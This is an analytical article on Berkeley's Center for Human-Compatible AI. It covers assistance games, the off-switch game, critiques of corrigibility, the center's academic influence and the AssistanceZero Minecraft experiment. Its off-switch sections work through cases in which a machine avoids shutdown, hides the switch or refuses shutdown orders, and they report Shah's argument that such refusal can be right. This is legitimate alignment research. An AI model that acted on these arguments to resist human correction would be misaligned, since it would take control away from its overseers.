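# The Center for Human-Compatible AI: its influence on academic alignment research and the criticisms of its program

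## What the center proposed: machines that are uncertain about human preferences

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is headquartered at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence, founded it in 2016. The center works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as the people it serves want or would endorse. In *Progress Report*, a review of the center's first four years, Russell (2020) described its aim as reorienting AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems, which people can still control even when the systems make decisions as well as humans or better. The program rests on one technical idea, and most criticism of the program is directed at that idea.

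Russell begins by criticizing how AI research defines its goal. Under what he calls the standard model, engineers give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine optimizes it as if it were complete and correct, which it rarely is. Russell's textbook describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. His large-scale example is social media, where he thinks algorithms that maximize engagement have driven users towards extremes. A better optimizer makes the problem worse because it finds more of the gaps between what the engineers wrote and what they meant. A machine with a fixed objective also treats a person shouting "stop" as an obstacle rather than as evidence that the objective may be wrong.

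The center's alternative has three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them using human behavior as evidence.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expressed these principles mathematically as a game between a human and a machine. The paper called it a CIRL game, but the center now prefers the name assistance game. At each step, the world is in a state s, and the human and the machine each take an action, aH and aR, from their own sets of actions. The state and the two actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aH, aR; θ), where θ stands for the reward parameters, which determine what the human wants. Both players know the prior, which is the probability distribution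 over the first state and θ, but only the human sees θ.

Each player follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, written πH and πR. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write out the quantity that the pair tries to maximize, the joint expected return:

J(πH, πR) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aHₜ, aRₜ; θ) ]

The sum runs over time steps t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E averages over the prior and over chance events in the world.

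The machine has an incentive to learn and ask questions without being programmed to do so, because its reward depends on the human's preferences, θ, and the human's actions carry information about them. Watching the human narrows the range of preferences the machine has to allow for. Asking a question takes a little time but can prevent a serious mistake. Waiting keeps options open until more evidence arrives. The machine learns what the human wants without coming to want it too. For example, a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning should bring coffee without wanting any itself.

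The human can also gain by teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the machine would take the two staples as a sign of a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second. Older methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infer a reward function from behavior, rule out this kind of teaching because they assume that the person acts as if no machine were watching. In a simulated navigation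 task with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than expert demonstrations did. The "human" in that test was an algorithm, so the experiment checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about people.

A robot that learns from a person's actions without assuming they are meant to teach it can remain wrong about what the person wants. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Placing the next block at the side suits both shapes, while placing it on top suits only the shape the human does not want. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the unwanted shape, no move the human can make will stop the robot from building it. If its initial belief in the right shape is 0.3, a block at the side raises that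 belief only to about 0.46, which is still below one half. They propose a robot that treats the human's move as a deliberate signal and reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have placed the block on top to remove all doubt. This works for a special class of games, but solving assistance games in general is computationally intractable.

### The off switch

The program's best-known result concerns whether a machine will let a human switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, since, as Russell likes to put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), presented at a major AI conference in 2017, gives the machine three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can defer by announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch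 itself off, which is worth 0.

A machine might estimate a 70% chance that its planned action is worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10.

| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 7 − 10e |

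Deferring to a faultless human has an expected value 3 higher than acting, because the human's veto prevents an expected loss of 3 (0.3 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring is strictly the best choice if the human decides rationally and the machine gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. The human's decision gives the machine free information, which can never make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

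If the person errs with probability e, the machine's expected payoff is 7 − 10e from deferring to her and 4 from acting on its own. It therefore defers only if she is wrong less than 30 percent of the time. When the stakes are equal on both sides, this threshold equals the machine's own chance of being wrong. If she decides by coin flip, deferring yields only 2, so the machine does better to act without her. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

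If the machine is wrongly certain that the action is worth +10, its expected value is 10 for acting and 10(1 − e) for deferring, where e is the chance that the human errs. Deferring therefore gains nothing if the human never errs, and lowers the expected value if she sometimes does. The action would in fact do harm, and the human's veto would prevent it, but the machine would treat the veto as a mistake.

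A confident machine can still defer if it assigns some probability to a rare disaster. Suppose it gives probability 0.99 to a gain of 10 and 0.01 to a loss of 500. Acting has an expected value of 4.9, while deferring to a person who errs with probability e has an expected value of 9.9 − 14.9e, so the machine defers to anyone who errs less than about a third of the time. Its deference depends on how much it could lose by being wrong and on whether it counts that loss as a possibility.

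The authors' own model of human error is kinder than a flat error rate, because their human errs mostly when little is at stake. For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. More uncertainty and a more discerning human push Δ up. A stronger opinion on the machine's part, in either direction, tends to push it down. A designer cannot simply turn the uncertainty up to the maximum, though, because a machine with no idea what people want is safe and useless. In the authors' calculations the machine is most valuable when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and extra uncertainty costs more as the number of possible actions grows.

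### What if the machine is uncertain about the wrong things?

The proofs assume that the machine's uncertainty is correctly specified. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, dropped that assumption. He gave the machine a 10 percent chance of a programming mistake, a sign error in its reward function, that its calculations do not account for. It can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With the sign error, the machine computes 2 + 52θ instead, so it always chooses the risky action, whatever the human advises. The human loses 50 in the 5 percent of cases where the error coincides with θ = 1. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, no human strategy can bring the total above zero. Adding an off switch that the machine may choose to obey does not help, because the faulty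 machine calculates no benefit from obeying it. Hard-coding obedience raises the expected value to 0.9, but only until the machine finds a route that avoids the place where the switch works.

Carey concluded that the last line of defense should work even if the designers have made mistakes elsewhere. He wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify and the machine would have no incentive to remove, and he thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. His example depends on a particular kind of error, but off switches are meant to protect against errors of that general kind.

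The center conceded some of this criticism. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda that the center lists among its own work, cites Carey's point that badly specified uncertainty can bring back resistance to correction. In the same year, Russell called the off-switch result a "partial solution" because a machine with a misspecified prior may come to believe, wrongly, that it knows human preferences perfectly, and may then resist shutdown. He maintained that the off-switch paper had made the problem easier to discuss by showing which assumptions the result depends on.

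Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a more general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty makes a machine defer only while the human knows something it does not. He points to an option that is better for the machine than accepting shutdown, which is to stay on, learn everything it can from people, and then act without them. In the example above, suppose the machine can find out by its own study whether the action is good, and that studying reduces the value of the outcome by c. Avoiding the switch and studying first is worth 7 − c, while deferring is worth 7 − 10e. Whenever c is less than 10e, the loss from the human's mistakes, the machine should keep the switch out of the human's reach. It can do so before it has learned anything, because it foresees that it will learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already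 noticed this gap. In their model, the human is the machine's only source of information, and they warned that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

If the machine learns the right preferences, the human gets what she wanted with fewer errors. The danger is that it learns the wrong ones. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simplified example in which a machine whose goal is to make paperclips in humanity's favorite color asks what the color is, is told "red", and starts making them. The post also includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell answered that a machine starting from a weak prior would act cautiously and ask permission, and that the example requires a designer to have given zero probability to everything except paperclips. He added that if the machine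 ended up only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 percent of the achievable value, they would still do far better than they would on their own. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain, and that any learning rule people now know how to write would settle far from true human values.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how much harm a small error would do. Russell's 99.9 percent figure measures the error by its harm to people, so it assumes that the machine's mistake does little harm. Yudkowsky thinks small mistakes in the learning rule lead to enormous losses, but he does not prove this either. His argument about the off switch is stronger than Russell's, because a good prior would make the machine trustworthy but not obedient.

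Rohin Shah, a co-author of several of the center's papers, accepts much of that description but denies that it is a defect. A toddler in a rage may wish its parents dead, but parents who cared about the child would not comply. By the same reasoning, an assistant that has the right set of possible preferences, and the right model of how people reveal them, is right to refuse some shutdown orders once it has learned enough. It would also not hurry, because with the whole future at stake, spending a thousand years on one question about human values could be worthwhile. Shah grants that nobody knows how to specify either the set of preferences or the model, so he does not regard assistance games as a solution to alignment. His argument seems correct for the machine he describes, but it means that the off switch no longer protects against the designers' mistakes, which was Carey's worry.

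Even a correctly specified machine may avoid being switched off if it knows more than its user. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a follow-up from the center, assumes a perfectly rational human but limits what she can see. She may have good reason to stop an action she would approve if she had the machine's information, and in optimal play the machine sometimes avoids shutdown. Better communication never lowers the pair's expected payoff, but allowing limited communication can make the machine defer less often.

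### Ranking shutdown above the task

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon rebuilt the off-switch problem as a signalling game, in which a player with private knowledge sends a message to a player without it. The human's message is a set of choices between options. The machine uses these choices to estimate her utility function and the margin of error in that estimate, then acts, defers or does nothing. As in the 2016 result, an uncertain machine always does best to defer to a rational human, and a certain machine never does best to defer to a fallible one. When the machine is uncertain and the human is fallible, whether deferring is best depends on the specific values in the game. In 1,000 simulated games, a machine that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred.

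They also found that a machine certain of the human's preferences avoids supervision if messages reduce her utility at all, even when she never errs. In the earlier example, deferring and acting were both worth 10, but if messages reduce her utility by 1, deferring is worth only 9.

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues stop relying on what the machine learns. Their machine ranks obeying a shutdown instruction above every task, so no amount of value from a task can outweigh it. This approach resembles Carey's module and departs from the center's original hope that uncertainty alone would lead to deference. Their model gives the machine no way to prevent the human from issuing the instruction, so it leaves out one of Carey's difficulties. They leave the question of how to build such a ranking into a working system to future research.

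### What "provably beneficial" promises

The phrase "provably beneficial" describes a conditional theorem. The theorem assumes that the human's real preferences are among those the machine considers possible, that the machine has the right model of how preferences produce behavior, and that both players start from the same prior and carry out the best joint plan. Under these assumptions, no other pair of policies would satisfy the human's preferences better on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped in 2016 for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along." They also noted that their calculation treats both players as programmable, which is untrue of the human. In 2020, Russell more carefully described such machines as provably beneficial "under some conditions."

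Under the theorem's assumptions, disobeying an order to shut down is sometimes the better policy for a machine, and the theorem offers no protection when those assumptions fail. The narrower claim, that a machine needs some doubt about its objective before it has a reason of its own to defer to a fallible human, has held up well. Benavoli and colleagues prove a version of it, and Yudkowsky's essay treats such uncertainty as a necessary but insufficient step.

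## How far the center made alignment an accepted academic subject

Russell wanted other researchers to treat alignment as a normal part of computer science. In his 2020 report, he listed "legitimacy building" among the center's goals. He reasoned that if its researchers were open about wanting to reduce the risks of AI, others would find it easier to publish papers and write grant proposals on the subject.

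A subject has academic legitimacy to the extent that people with no stake in it treat it as ordinary work. Selective general conferences accept papers on such a subject, departments hire people who study it, textbooks and courses cover it, governments fund it, and researchers in other areas think it is worth studying. Most of the figures on the center's contribution to alignment's legitimacy come from its own progress reports, which it had an incentive to make favorable. The main exceptions are its funder's records and a series of surveys.

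### The funder's bet

The center began as an attempt to build a field. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. The funder expected a center to make alignment easier for newcomers to find and discuss, and to "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. Its own research suggested that philanthropists who succeeded in building fields very often funded academic centers. It also knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on the risks of AI.

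When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it recorded a 50% chance that after two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisors would think the center had "a reasonably good reputation in the field." The spending target was harder to meet than it looks, because the grant averaged only $1.1 million a year and Russell had already committed most of his other funding. The reputation target was easy to meet because it required only one favorable advisor.

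In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a second five-year grant, which it lists at $11,955,246 after an update in April 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, roughly double the first grant and about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had said the center could eventually spend. The increase suggests that the funder was satisfied, but it is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought. The center also depended heavily on this one funder. The EA Forum's reference page *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists about $18 million from three donors as of June 2022, 95 percent of it from Open Philanthropy.

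The second grant was due to last until about 2026. The same funder has since made smaller grants for work in and around the center. One provides $1,050,000 over two years for the center's interns (Longterm Wiki, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*). In February 2025, the funder also gave $775,000 to the Berkeley lab of Anca Dragan, one of the center's founding investigators (Longterm Wiki, *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*).

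### Publishing where everyone else publishes

Russell thought the center's approach had to become normal in mainstream AI rather than stay inside a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community." The center therefore sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences. It presented CIRL in 2016 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the off-switch paper in 2017 at IJCAI, which covers all of AI. *Inverse Reward Design*, which treats an engineer's reward function as imperfect evidence of what the engineer wants, also appeared at NeurIPS in 2017. Later papers went to ICML and ICLR, two other selective machine-learning conferences.

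The center also helped an idea from outside academia through peer review. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured that two systems with limited computing power could come to cooperate if each could inspect the other. By Russell's account, they had struggled to make the argument rigorous enough for a journal. Andrew Critch first developed a proof at MIRI and saw it through peer review at the center, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

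Russell believed that the center's conference papers had "helped to establish AI safety as a respectable field within mainstream AI," and he repeated the sentence unchanged in *CHAI Progress Report* (2022). This is the center's own judgment, and conference acceptances support only part of it. Reviewers could accept CIRL as a contribution to inverse reinforcement learning, already an established topic, without sharing Russell's worry about machines that resist being switched off. Still, the center showed that work on alignment could produce the publications a doctoral student needs.

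Russell reported 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, but counting papers exaggerates the center's influence because not everything its researchers publish is about alignment. The publications he listed in 2023 include safety research, such as an attack that beats superhuman Go programs, but also a paper on diagnosing hepatitis B.

Citations give some idea of how much attention the work received. The 2020 report links to citation totals for four former students on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. By that September, Dorsa Sadigh had 1,201 citations, Jaime Fernández Fisac 697, Dylan Hadfield-Menell 519 and Rohin Shah 72. Hadfield-Menell was the first author of the CIRL, off-switch and inverse reward design papers, so none of the three can have had more than 519 citations by then. Even that many, though good for a young researcher's paper, would fall far short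 of showing that AI research had changed direction.

Citation counts are also a poor way to compare the center with AI companies. The companies' best-known alignment papers describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of its outputs. People who use a method cite it whatever they think of alignment. Some citations are criticisms, as when Carey cited CIRL to show where it fails. A textbook can also bring an idea to thousands of students who will never write a paper, and who therefore aren't reflected in citation counts.

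### Teaching and hiring

Russell already had an unusually good way of reaching students. According to his 2020 report, almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries use *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. The fourth edition, published in 2020, explains the risks of the standard model and the principles of the center's alternative, and includes most of the technical material from the center's main papers. Lecturers choose which chapters to teach, so the book can't ensure, as Russell wrote that it does, that current and future AI students understand the importance of reducing risks. Most of these universities presumably chose it for other reasons. Russell could also have added a chapter on alignment without a center, although he would have had much less technical work to put in it.

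Russell taught three graduate courses on alignment at Berkeley between 2016 and 2020. The first, with Dragan, began in the spring of 2016, months before the center opened. The second, with Critch, covered the safety and control of artificial general intelligence. Two philosophers and an economist helped teach the third. Fisac became interested in the center's work in the 2016 course, then attended its seminar and contributed to several of its papers. He is now a professor at Princeton.

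Faculty appointments are stronger evidence of acceptance than courses, because departments have few positions and could have hired someone else. Besides Fisac, former students who became professors include Sadigh at Stanford, Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon. Karthika Mohan, a former postdoctoral researcher, went to Oregon State. Hadfield-Menell's appointment is the strongest evidence because, as far as the center knew, he was the first person hired by a major university after a job talk focused on the risks of misalignment and the center's new model.

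Sadigh's appointment is weaker evidence that alignment had been accepted. She came to the center from another Berkeley lab, through a collaboration with Dragan. Russell counted 33 of the 44 papers she had written since July 2016, and 12 of Fisac's 21, as directly related to the center's goals. But his examples of her work include robotic assistance for people with disabilities and a method for easing traffic congestion, so a department could have hired her as a roboticist without having any view on alignment.

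The center also attracted students to Berkeley. Russell reported that more applicants to the university's AI lab were mentioning the center, and that a record six new doctoral students joined the center in the fall of 2020. Several of the center's investigators sat on the lab's admissions committee.

### Workshops and public money

The center's annual workshop had 30 participants in 2017, 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when it met online. For the tenth, in June 2026, the organizers invited about 250 people, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). In the early years the center chose participants largely on the recommendation of past participants, so part of the growth came through personal connections. By their own account, a little over half of the 2020 participants made significant changes to their work as a result of the workshop.

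By 2026 the center's workshop had become a host for alignment research in general, including work that owed little to the center's founding idea. Its open call for posters suggested fifteen topics, including guardrails for language models, interpretability and AI governance. Assistance games shared one of the fifteen with human–AI collaboration. An earlier CHAI workshop had a session on "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly in order to study the behavior.

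Public funding is the weakest evidence that the center made alignment an accepted academic subject. In October 2022 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for a workshop in Berkeley on provably safe and beneficial AI. The workshop aimed to produce a research agenda for AI systems whose behavior engineers can verify, and its 51 attendees included specialists in control theory, programming languages and law. It came six years after the center opened, and Russell called it the center's first government-funded workshop. The report that includes his remark describes the center as supported by gifts from independent donors. Russell had hoped for far more from the NSF in 2016, when he applied for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years.

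### What other researchers think

The best independent evidence comes from AI Impacts, a group that surveys machine-learning researchers about the future of AI. It shows them a short version of Russell's argument against imperfect objectives, including the claim that a capable system will try to acquire resources to complete its task. It then asks whether the argument describes an important problem and how valuable it is to work on that problem today.

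AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) provides a baseline from about the time the center opened. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the questions with authors from NeurIPS and ICML.

| Researchers' answers | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's argument points at a problem of at least moderate importance | about two thirds | 82% |
| The problem is at least as valuable to work on today as other problems in AI | about a third | 60% |
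| Society should prioritize AI safety research more, or much more | 49% | 69% |
| Society should prioritize it much more | 14% | 33% |

The rise in the second row matters most for academic legitimacy because it concerns how researchers should spend their time. Even in 2022, 40 percent thought the problem less valuable to work on than other problems. Only 17 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and those already interested in AI risk may have been more likely to reply. Russell's name in the question may also have encouraged agreement, but it appeared in both years, so it doesn't easily explain the change.

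*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, from fall 2023, of 2,778 authors from six publication venues. Forty-one percent called the problem very important, and 13 percent placed it among the most important in the field. The combined 54 percent is slightly below the 58 percent of 2022, although the wider range of venues makes the comparison inexact. Respondents still did not generally think the problem was more valuable to work on than other problems.

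Many researchers, then, accept that alignment is important without wanting to work on it. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) similarly states that the problem "has not taken root in the minds of practitioners." It attributes this partly to the alignment literature, which confuses catastrophes that a system brings about strategically with those that happen because small changes in a complex world can have large effects. Any complex technology can cause accidents of the second kind, so a theory that counts them as misalignment classifies everything as unsafe and is no use to engineers. The paper offers its own formal definition of alignment and proves that most machine-learning algorithms then in use do not have the strategic problem. Although it criticizes the existing theory, it takes the subject seriously enough to try to improve that theory.

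In *analyze transcripts*, a summary of interviews with AI researchers, participants were also "pretty split" on whether the argument for an alignment problem was valid.

### Would it have happened anyway?

In 2016, about two thirds of researchers already thought Russell's argument was at least moderately important, so the center cannot have caused that level of agreement. The share rose over the next six years, and the center may have contributed, but the surveys included no question about what changed people's minds.

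Some of the earlier support may have come from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on beneficial AI and its open letter, which called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Russell co-chaired the conference, and his report lists it among events he had helped organize "since CHAI's inception," although it took place the year before the center opened. Crediting the conference more therefore means crediting the center less, though much of the credit still goes to Russell.

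*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from June 2016, is a stronger rival explanation for alignment's acceptance as an academic subject. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors from companies and universities described possible accidents, such as harmful side effects and systems exploiting their rewards, in ordinary machine-learning terms. Researchers could work on these problems without accepting any particular view of superintelligence or learning a new kind of game theory. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long academic survey, cites the paper. *Concrete Problems* gave students an entry point closer to the deep-learning methods many of them already used, and it did not depend on the center's existence.

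ChatGPT came too late to explain the change between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts closed its second survey on August 3, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A year later, the share of researchers who considered Russell's problem at least very important was no higher. ChatGPT did make the subject far more prominent outside the field. Russell called its release a turning point that took AI's promise and perils "beyond hypothetical debate and into mainstream discussion."

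Advances in AI may also help to explain why universities are now setting up their own centers. In October 2026, another University of California campus announced a center to study the alignment, evaluation and human oversight of AI agents (Fox, *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence*). The announcement presented the center as a response to systems that can already plan and carry out complex tasks. Now that such systems exist, a university has less need of Berkeley's example than it would have had in 2016.

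Philanthropic money is harder to separate from the center's influence, because it also funded the center. Coefficient Giving, one of the center's funders, now pays for similar work elsewhere. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes a grant of $412,500 to a team led by a Canadian professor. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments from several funders to a research organization founded by Adam Gleave, a former student at the center. With that much money available, some professors would probably be working on alignment today even if the center had never existed.

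In 2016 Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give the center substantial support soon, and it understood that Russell would not announce such a center without substantial new money. The center therefore probably made the most difference in its first few years, when there were fewer alternatives. Its influence is easiest to see in the careers of students such as Fisac and Hadfield-Menell, who began working on alignment when few professors could have supervised them.

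## Whether assistance games can work with large-scale deep learning

Some critics think the center designed assistance games, its central idea, for a kind of AI that nobody is building. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* described them as "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning." Deep learning trains a large neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well. The essay grouped Russell's agenda with other theoretical work from before 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. It argued that such work had done very little to show how to align powerful AI.

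The essay cited Rohin Shah and another alignment researcher, Alex Turner. Shah rejected the description of his view. He had co-written a paper that used deep learning to solve assistance games, but he called himself mildly against doing more work on them. Turner, replying through another commenter, agreed with moderate confidence that assistance games were mostly irrelevant. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had earlier written that Russell's proposal almost entirely fails to address the core problems Ngo expects, and that many people in the alignment community agree.

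Shah separates what an AI system should do from how to make it do that. Assistance games answer the first question by having the system act like an assistant that is unsure what its user wants. Deep learning is one answer to the second, so engineers can use it to train a network to play an assistance game. But Shah thinks the second question is more pressing and that assistance games offer little help with it. He compared them to the rocket equation, which would be an exciting discovery for anyone trying to reach the moon but would leave nearly all the work still to do. A critic in the same debate replied that assistance games do less than 5 percent of the conceptual work of alignment, and that the rocket equation does much more than that for a moon landing.

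The charge of irrelevance combines four claims:

- An assistance game needs explicit probabilities over an enormous space of possible rewards.
- It needs an accurate human model, and behavior alone does not determine what people want.
- Planning under so much uncertainty takes too much computation.
- Deep learning selects a network by its behavior, so designers cannot specify that it reasons as an assistant.

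### What behavior reveals about preferences

Suppose a woman says she wants to save money but buys an expensive lunch every day. She may value the lunches more than the savings, or she may value the savings more and lack self-control. Her purchases fit both explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that simplicity is not enough to decide between such explanations.

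More data may not help either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the evidence equally well, even when the evidence is unlimited. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding one point to the value of every outcome doesn't change which outcome is best. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when two reward functions agree in every situation the machine has observed but disagree in a new one. The analysis covers comparisons between behaviors as well as expert demonstrations, so it also applies to RLHF, which learns from comparisons.

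This kind of ambiguity is less of a problem for assistance games than a wrong model of the human. The machine can keep both explanations of the woman's lunches and ask her before doing anything that would be right under only one of them. But if it assumes that she always does what is best for her, it will conclude that she prefers the lunches, and each further lunch will make it more confident.

Researchers at the center knew about this problem. Russell (2020), in the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, called misspecification "somewhat inevitable" when machines learn from people's physical behavior. Shah said on the podcast AXRP (2020) that existing techniques assumed people act optimally, which he called "clearly false." Listing all human biases by hand seemed hard, so he and his colleagues had investigated whether deep learning could learn them.

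Another participant in the online debate pointed out that people's current behavior provides very little information about how they would rank distant futures. Shah answered that a realistic human model would include what people say, and that people can tell a machine they do not want to be enslaved. The machine would still need a way to judge when such statements are reliable.

### An assistant that builds houses

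Until 2025, researchers had tried assistance games only on small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. It is set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the human player sees a blueprint of a house, but both the human and the assistant can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, placing and breaking blocks. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong change.

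The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that tries actions and reinforces those that lead to reward. The assistant's partner was a fixed program that imitated human players. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. An untrained assistant usually places the wrong blocks, so early training mainly taught it to leave blocks alone. The shared score also depended on the partner's actions, which made it harder to determine which of the assistant's actions had helped.

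The assistant's share of the finished house rose to 7 percent when it was rewarded only for its own actions and given an added training signal for placing correct blocks. But rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes the shared reward that defines an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could have a reason to stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

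Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor which blocks will earn points, so the network in AssistanceZero has four "heads," or outputs, that fill in what the search needs:

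- the policy head proposes the assistant's next action;
- the value head estimates how much reward will follow;
- the reward head gives the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house;
- the human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

A tree search uses the predicted house and the predicted human actions to simulate the results of different moves. Training then makes the policy head more likely to choose the moves the search favored. It also corrects the other heads' predictions by comparing them with the reward that followed, the true blueprint and the human's actual moves.

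The assistant also needed a realistic partner to practice with. The researchers recorded five people playing 18 games, nine of them with an experienced human assistant, and compared eight models of human players. Programs trained only to maximize reward were too fast to stand in for people, finishing about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for people. Programs that only imitated people made small errors that accumulated, and after ten minutes the best had finished about 41 percent, compared with 80 percent for people. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which reached 75 percent.

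The researchers compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained in a way that resembled the early stages of training a language model. This second assistant first learned to predict the moves in 10,000 simulated games without seeing the blueprints, and then learned to imitate the human expert. Real participants also built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone and with each of three assistants, in random order, and rated how helpful each assistant was.

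| Assistant | Actions taken by the human model | Share of house built by the assistant | Participants' helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation-trained | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often broke the other wrong ones itself.

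This is good evidence that assistance games can produce a useful assistant, but the setting was favorable. The reward had a simple form that the designers knew, and during training they could check the assistant's guesses against the correct blueprint, whereas nobody has a complete record of what a person wants. The imitation-trained assistant was also a weak comparison because it learned from only about nine games of expert help, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for it.

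Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with RLHF. They argued that people would struggle to judge single actions in Minecraft, where more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements and it is hard to say whether stepping left was better than stepping up. That reason is fair, but without the comparison, the experiment does not show that assistance games are better than RLHF, the method they are supposed to replace.

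### Which objections survive

AssistanceZero weakens the objection about explicit probabilities. Its network gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers in all, rather than one for each of 10^400 possible houses. This works because a house divides into parts that the designers can list in advance. There is no such list for human preferences. Shah chose not to work on assistance games because he thought researchers lacked good techniques for handling probabilities over complicated rewards, and he expected human-level AI to arrive before those techniques did.

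The objection about computation is weaker still. Finding the best possible plan remains intractable in general, but an assistant can be useful without the best plan. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid the problem in their special class of games, where the human's first move reveals the goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead asked what a fast algorithm can guarantee. Russell is a co-author of this paper too.

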